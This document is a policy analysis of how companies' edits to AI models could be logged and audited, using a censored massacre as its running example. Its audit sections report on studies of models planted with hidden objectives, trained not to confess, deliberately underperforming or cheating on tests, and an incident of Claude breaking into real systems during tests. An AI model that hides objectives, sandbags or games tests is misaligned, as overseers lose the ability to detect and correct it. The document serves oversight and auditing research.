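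A log becomes effective when software rejects anything missing from it. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari help enforce Certificate Transparency, which aims to have browsers reject any certificate that is missing from the logs. A certificate company that wants customers must therefore log what it issues. No popular chatbot app currently gives AI companies a similar reason to log their edits. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar rule for systems that connect language models to outside tools. The proposed system rejects any component whose signed description fails a check and logs the rest.

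Attestation has to cover everything that shapes the answer. A company could truthfully attest that the weights are unchanged while a new line in the system prompt instructs the model to use the word "disturbances". The fingerprint should therefore include the system prompt and the output filter. Web pages that the model retrieves change every hour, so the company would instead have to attest to the list of permitted sources and the program that chooses among them. Companies also test several versions of a product on different users at once, so the log would have to include every version.

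Secure hardware requires suitable chips, a good deal of engineering, and trust in the chip's manufacturer. The logging itself need not slow a system much. *Right to History* cites a design that placed an append-only memory in the trusted part of a computer with an overhead of about 4 percent. But that design coordinated groups of servers, so its overhead is weak evidence of how much a large language model run this way would slow down.

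A cryptographic proof of inference does not require trusting the chip. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, then provides an answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computation than producing the answer, so the method is more practical for spot checks, in which an inspector picks a few answers and demands proofs for them, than for every message. Neither method would expose a lie in the log, but together with the log they would stop a company from secretly running a model it had never recorded.

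### What companies and platforms do now

Companies commonly publish release notes when they update a model, but these mostly describe new features and better test scores. A reader could not learn from them that the model's answer about one historical fact had changed. A proper edit log would also keep the old wording, unlike Anthropic's changelog for the Claude Fable 5 system card.

xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, after the incidents of 2025, comes closer. GitHub is built on a program called Git, which links successive versions by their hashes, much as Nagaraj's chain does. But the owner of a collection can replace its history, and only people who saved a copy would notice. Nor does publication prove that the prompt on GitHub is the one that Grok receives.

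Youssef and colleagues point out that on platforms that distribute open models, an uploader can give a tampered model a name similar to the original's. They propose verifying whether an uploaded model results from the training its publisher describes. Because compulsory checks would be difficult, they also suggest a voluntary "Edit Declaration Badge". The platform would give the badge and a prominent place in its collections to publishers who disclose which editing methods they used and which facts they changed.

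The badge would take little effort to provide and would help honest publishers. But a malicious publisher could declare nine harmless edits, omit a harmful tenth and still get the badge, which would make the tampered model look safer than a model with no declared edits. The badge should therefore require at least a comparison of the old and new weights, which can reveal changes in places that the declared edits don't explain.

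Youssef and colleagues also propose models that resist editing, in which an edit damages the model's general abilities unless the editor has a private key. Nobody has yet shown that this works well. It might stop a stranger from tampering with a downloaded model, but it would not stop the company in the massacre example, because the company would hold the key.

### The EU's threshold for modifications

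The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and it treats a developer's own edits differently from edits by others. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act count everything the original developer does to a model after its main training starts, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout, so this duty covers even small edits.

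However, the documentation is a poor substitute for an edit log. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers things such as the model's architecture, training, testing, data and energy use. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can request it, and businesses that build on the model receive a separate version. The public sees only a summary of the training content and whatever else the developer chooses to release. A developer could call a round of edits "routine factual updates" without naming the massacre. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

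Anyone else who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even above the threshold, the modifier has to document only the modification.

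Small edits fall far below the threshold. According to the guidelines, training compute is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so for the same model one can compare the amounts of data alone. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion word-pieces, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. The recipe that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a false fact takes 80,000 documents. At 1,000 word-pieces each, that is 80 million word-pieces, or about one sixty-thousandth of the threshold, and an edit with ROME uses a single example.

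The Commission had sensible reasons for this rule. It did not want to burden every small business that adapts a model, and it expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Compute is a fair indicator of whether a modification gives a model dangerous new abilities, but not of whether it makes the model lie. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

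### Correction notices and takedown databases

Scientific journals have long kept a kind of public edit log. When a journal corrects a paper, it normally publishes a dated notice, linked to the paper, that explains the error. Good newspapers add a note to the corrected article. In both cases, readers see the notice where they would otherwise have seen the error.

A chatbot could do something similar by adding a line such as "This answer changed on 5 March; see log entry 4,211". This is hard because a model has no fixed article to attach the note to. A program would have to recognise every question that touches the edited fact, and edits stored outside a model have the same weakness. Even if the program missed some questions, a careful reader could still search a public log for every entry about the city.

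Databases of takedown requests are more useful for edits that somebody outside the company demanded. Meta, X and Google publish some information about government requests to remove content. Lumen, a public database, holds copies of many takedown requests that companies have chosen to share, so researchers can read the demands as well as count them. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to make disclosures about a model from training onward, including regular reports after release. Notifying individual users also seems workable at scale. After a recommendation from the Board, Meta began in 2024 to tell users when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

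These databases depend on what companies submit, and they share the sealed-entry problem, since a published request to remove a link can lead readers to it. They also have an advantage that an edit log would lack, because a person whose post disappears knows what it said and can complain. When a company edits a model's account of a massacre, no particular person loses anything they would notice.

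### What a log cannot prove

A tamper-evident log proves what the company recorded and when, but not that the stated reason is true. Laurie and colleagues write that their logs make it possible to detect a false certificate but do not prevent anyone from issuing one. Website owners can recognise a false certificate because they know which ones they ordered. But the only people who know the true reason for an edit may be the official and the managers who took the call.

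As transparency.dev explains, witnesses check that nobody has rewritten the log and ignore the contents of its entries. They therefore don't fill this gap. If the company recorded the massacre edit as a correction that nobody had requested, every witness would still sign the log, and every inclusion proof would be valid.

The false entry would still be useful because it would permanently record the date, the old and new answers, who approved the change and the reason the company gave at the time. If the official's message leaked two years later, the company could not claim that it had already disclosed the request, and a court could compare the message with the entry. Until something leaks, however, only someone who can question the approver and read the company's internal messages is likely to discover the lie. Nagaraj similarly concludes that, for models that keep learning, continuous logging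 can narrow what periodic audits have to examine but can't replace them.

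## Third-party audit of edits

A log entry may be false, for example if it records the massacre edit as a correction that nobody requested. To expose such an entry, an outside auditor would have to compare it with the model, the company's files and the memories of the people who approved the edit.

### How an audit could catch a disguised edit

The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody has yet tried it on a commercial model.

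The auditor first chooses which entries to examine. A purely random sample would probably miss a single edit such as the one about the massacre. It would be better to examine every edit that concerns governments, officials, elections or recent history, and to sample the rest at random in case the company filed such an edit under another subject, such as hospital statistics. The sample should include sealed entries, so some auditors must be people who can be trusted with the pathogen step. The auditor should draw the sample after the company has published the log's root, so that the company can't rewrite the chosen entries unnoticed.

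For each chosen entry, the auditor loads the model versions from before and after the edit, checks their fingerprints against the log and repeats the logged test questions many times. The company wrote those questions, so the auditor adds others that approach the fact indirectly, such as how many gunshot patients the city's hospital admitted that week. In the massacre example, the auditor would find that a vague account had replaced a specific one and that the entry cited nothing to support the change. These findings are enough to reject the label "correction", but they don't show why the company made the edit.

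Some edits may be missing from the log. The auditor therefore asks for deployment records, which list the weights, system prompt and filter that served users each day, and looks for combinations that the log doesn't include. A company could also hide an edit inside a large update that it did log. To find these edits, the auditor asks successive versions the same set of questions and compares their answers. If one answer in a hundred appears to change by chance, 5,000 questions produce about 50 false alarms, which a small team can read through. The questions have to stay secret so that the company can't design its edits to avoid changing those answers.

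Auditors can apply the swap test to the company's decisions as well as to the model's answers. Suppose officials asked for 40 changes last year and the company made 36 of them, while survivors' groups and journalists asked for 40 and got nine. If reviewers who don't know who made each request judge the evidence equally good for both sets of requests, the company is favouring officials. Someone who could only question the model would never see the refused requests.

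The auditor then interviews the people who approved the suspicious edits, separately and without their managers. The auditor can start by asking what evidence they had seen when they signed. Someone who believed they were fixing an error should be able to name a source. If someone instead remembers a call about the licence, they have identified the missing requester. People forget and lie, so the auditor checks their answers against messages and calendars from the days before the edit.

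Finally, the auditor publishes a verdict of correction, concealment, censorship or undetermined, with reasons. The company may point out factual mistakes and ask the auditor to leave out dangerous details, but it may not change the verdict. For a sealed edit, the auditor can publish the verdict and the broad category without naming the subject.

### What each level of access allows

Few auditors get all the access that this procedure requires. In the table, each level includes the ones above it.

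| Access | What an auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Refusals, unequal treatment of matched cases, and changes over time if someone saved old answers | Which component changed, and who ordered it |
| Current weights | Traces of some edits, and knowledge that the model holds but doesn't state | Edits in the prompt, the filter or the sources |
| Earlier versions | When the weights changed, and often the subject | Whether a change was part of an honest update |
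| Prompts, filters, sources and training data | Edits outside the weights, and invented documents | Why the company made them |
| Internal messages and staff | Who asked, and what reasons people gave at the time | Whatever people destroyed or will not admit |

Access to a model's weights is a poor substitute for access to its prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger gave their specially trained model a false fact in a marked field of the prompt, it sometimes invented authorities to support the fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. They also examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words an internal state points towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up no more often than when a model recalled true facts. An auditor could therefore study this model's internal states while it repeated the false claim and see no sign that it was false, although the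 claim would be in plain text in the prompt.

### Exercises with planted behaviours

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which they train a model to behave badly in some hidden way and then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier games. In the first, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored. In the second, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

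AuditBench uses an AI investigator, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, because people can't replay a game once they know the answer. It tests the investigator on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each version learned its behaviour from either invented documents or example conversations, and was then trained not to confess, by a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

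The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58 percent with the best tool. In that tool, a second model wrote many opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had been trained to keep its secret. The tool doesn't need access to the weights, but it does need plain-text continuation, which ordinary chatbots don't offer.

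Tools that read or altered the model's internal states helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One such tool, meant to push a model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22 percent, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those faults.

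A tool could also produce a good clue that the investigator failed to use. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. More capable investigators may well do better.

These rates are only a loose guide to audits of edits. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary answers, where the investigator found them reliably. Others appeared only on particular subjects or in particular settings, as the massacre edit would, but none of the planted behaviours was a single changed fact. The investigator was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous. On the other hand, none of the tools let the investigator compare the model with its earlier version, and that comparison is why the activation method worked so well on finetuned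 models. Models trained on invented documents were the easiest to audit. With the weaker training against confession, the average success rate on them was 51 percent, compared with 22 percent for the hardest models, which had learned from conversations. That is mildly encouraging because invented documents are the best-tested way to implant a deep false belief, though a censor who read the paper might switch to conversations.

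### Limits on verifying erasure

An auditor may also have to check a company's claim that it has erased something from a model. This could be information about a private man's old debt or, after the company has failed an audit, the invented documents about "disturbances".

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's weights can't prove that a company removed the influence of particular training documents. Training proceeds in small batches, and each step moves the weights by the average of the changes computed for the batch's documents. If the changes for two documents are 3 and 5 at some weight, it moves by 4. Two other documents, with changes of 2 and 6, also move it by 4, so the result doesn't reveal which pair the company used. A company could therefore leave its model untouched, replace the unwanted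 documents in its training records with acceptable ones that have the same effect, and show that the records lead to the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. When a friend wants a brick back, the builder can deny using it, because a painted brick from someone else would look the same. They conclude that an auditor can verify unlearning only as a procedure, so the company has to use a method designed for outside scrutiny and prove that it followed it.

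The experiments involved models that label examples, and faking the training records of a large chatbot might be much harder. The result also matters less for censorship than for privacy. A survivor mostly wants to know whether the model describes the killings, which an auditor can check by asking it. Marino and colleagues reason similarly about the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. They think unlearning used to meet this requirement should be judged mainly by the model's accuracy and needs no guarantee that the bad data left no trace. They add that finding all the data behind an error can be difficult, and that some studies suggest removing only part of it may backfire.

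An auditor with both versions of a model has more evidence to examine. *TAPE* (2025) proposes judging an erasure entirely from the difference between the models before and after the edit, so the auditor doesn't have to take part in the original training. Such methods are probably better at showing that an erasure failed than at confirming that it worked. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that a rigorous audit could still detect supposedly unlearned texts with very high confidence.

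Audits can also leak private information. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a company that may carry out only part of an erasure and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the rest of the data. The auditor can only question the model. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows, they proved that:

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

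Here α is the chance that a cheating company passes the audit, and α′ is the chance that an honest one fails. β measures how much the audit helps the auditor tell whether a particular record is among the data the company kept. κ is larger when that record affects the model much as the erased data does. In the experiments, κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed records when the erased data made up no more than a tenth of the total. If κ is 0.2 and α and α′ are both 0.05, β is at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. An auditor who would otherwise guess right half the time would be right about 59 percent of the time.

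Most records were much less exposed than this. The proof covers only simple models for which training has a single best solution, although tests on neural networks that classified shopping records and small pictures showed a similar trade-off. Tang and colleagues did not test language models. If the result extends to them, an auditor who works for the government and already has a copy of a survivor's statement might learn whether the company still holds it.

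The law may not require the kind of erasure that an auditor can check. Bogen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) point out that a person's GDPR request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what the model says about them. Neither deleting the data nor blocking the answer guarantees the other, so an auditor has to state which of the two the verdict covers. Hutson and colleagues suggest that companies use lighter filters for everyday safety and more thorough unlearning methods for legally significant requests, because those methods leave a record that can stand up in an audit.

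### What independent reviewers may see now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. The reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research rather than suppressed facts, but they show what a company will currently let outsiders read and publish.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published only in part. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

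Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a right of veto makes favourable reviews more likely to appear than unfavourable ones, and the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks.

Newer terms are better. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

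Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. As with a sealed log entry, readers know that something is missing and roughly why, but they have to trust METR about what it was.

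Access to internal documents still revealed something that no outsider could have found by questioning a model. In August, Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an audit of edits, the equivalent would be an edit logged as a "correction" but discussed in an internal memo that mentions a licence.

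Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Similarly, a company that had to collect every version of its system prompt for an auditor might discover an employee's unauthorised edit.

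Other developers have allowed some outside review too. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the four companies use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### What the state laws cover

These arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Three American states have gone further.

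Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

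None of these laws seems to cover the massacre edit. California's statute concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A false account of a past killing doesn't qualify. The New York and Illinois laws have similar aims, so the Illinois auditors will most likely check whether developers manage catastrophic risks as they promised.

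Under these laws, an auditor could check whether a company withholds enough about pathogens, but the laws don't require anyone to check whether it withholds too much, or whether it has used the "biological weapons" category to hide an old laboratory leak. Legislators could extend the Illinois audits to cover the edit log. The auditors will already be working inside the companies, although people hired to assess weapons risks may know little about history or politics.

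### Captured auditors and possible remedies

An auditor is captured when they come to serve the people they are supposed to check. Payment is the most familiar cause. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm with that much at stake has a reason to avoid offending its client, though this doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient.

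METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also published unwelcome findings. METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. But few organisations could do this work without charging anyone. A levy on all large developers could pay for it, provided an independent body assigned the auditors so that no company could hire a friendlier firm the next year.

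Government funding would solve the payment problem but make the massacre edit harder to expose. The official who threatened the company's licence might be a colleague of the people who appoint its auditors. Even without appointing anyone, a government could control the audit by deciding who gets the security clearance to read sealed entries. China's testing standard shows that a state can require careful tests that don't check whether answers are true.

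Honest, independent auditors can also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three auditors has a 30 percent chance of missing an edit that favours one party. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3 percent. If they make the same mistakes because they share a political outlook, that chance stays near 30 percent, and the second and third auditors add almost nothing.

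The natural remedy is a panel whose members differ in politics and profession, such as a historian, an engineer and a lawyer nominated by different parties. Members may still defend their own side or trade verdicts, so the panel should publish dissenting opinions and not require unanimity, which would let one partisan member block a finding. Members should also have to state which evidence persuaded them, so that readers can tell a dispute about hospital records from one about the government.

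Auditors from several countries would help most where the suppressing government controls everything else. That government could still forbid the company from showing them internal documents, or the company could run a separate model for that country and keep it out of the audit. The foreign auditors could at least report that they had been refused access. They would also bring their own governments' interests, so no single country should be able to appoint a majority of the auditors.

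People outside the company should also be able to appeal. A company that disagrees with a verdict has lawyers to contest it, but a survivor who thinks the panel wrongly accepted the word "disturbances" may not. Anyone who can cite a log entry and produce relevant evidence should be able to ask a different panel to review the verdict. Organised groups would abuse this right, so the second panel should be free to dismiss repeated complaints that offer nothing new. It should also be able to reopen an old verdict when a document leaks or an archive opens.

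A panel can learn of an unrecorded telephone call only if someone who knows about it is willing to talk. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. An engineer who was told to rewrite the account of the massacre would probably not qualify. General employment law may protect someone who reports a crime, but the edit may be legal where the engineer works. Protection should therefore cover any employee who tells an auditor that a log entry is false, whether or not the edit broke a law.
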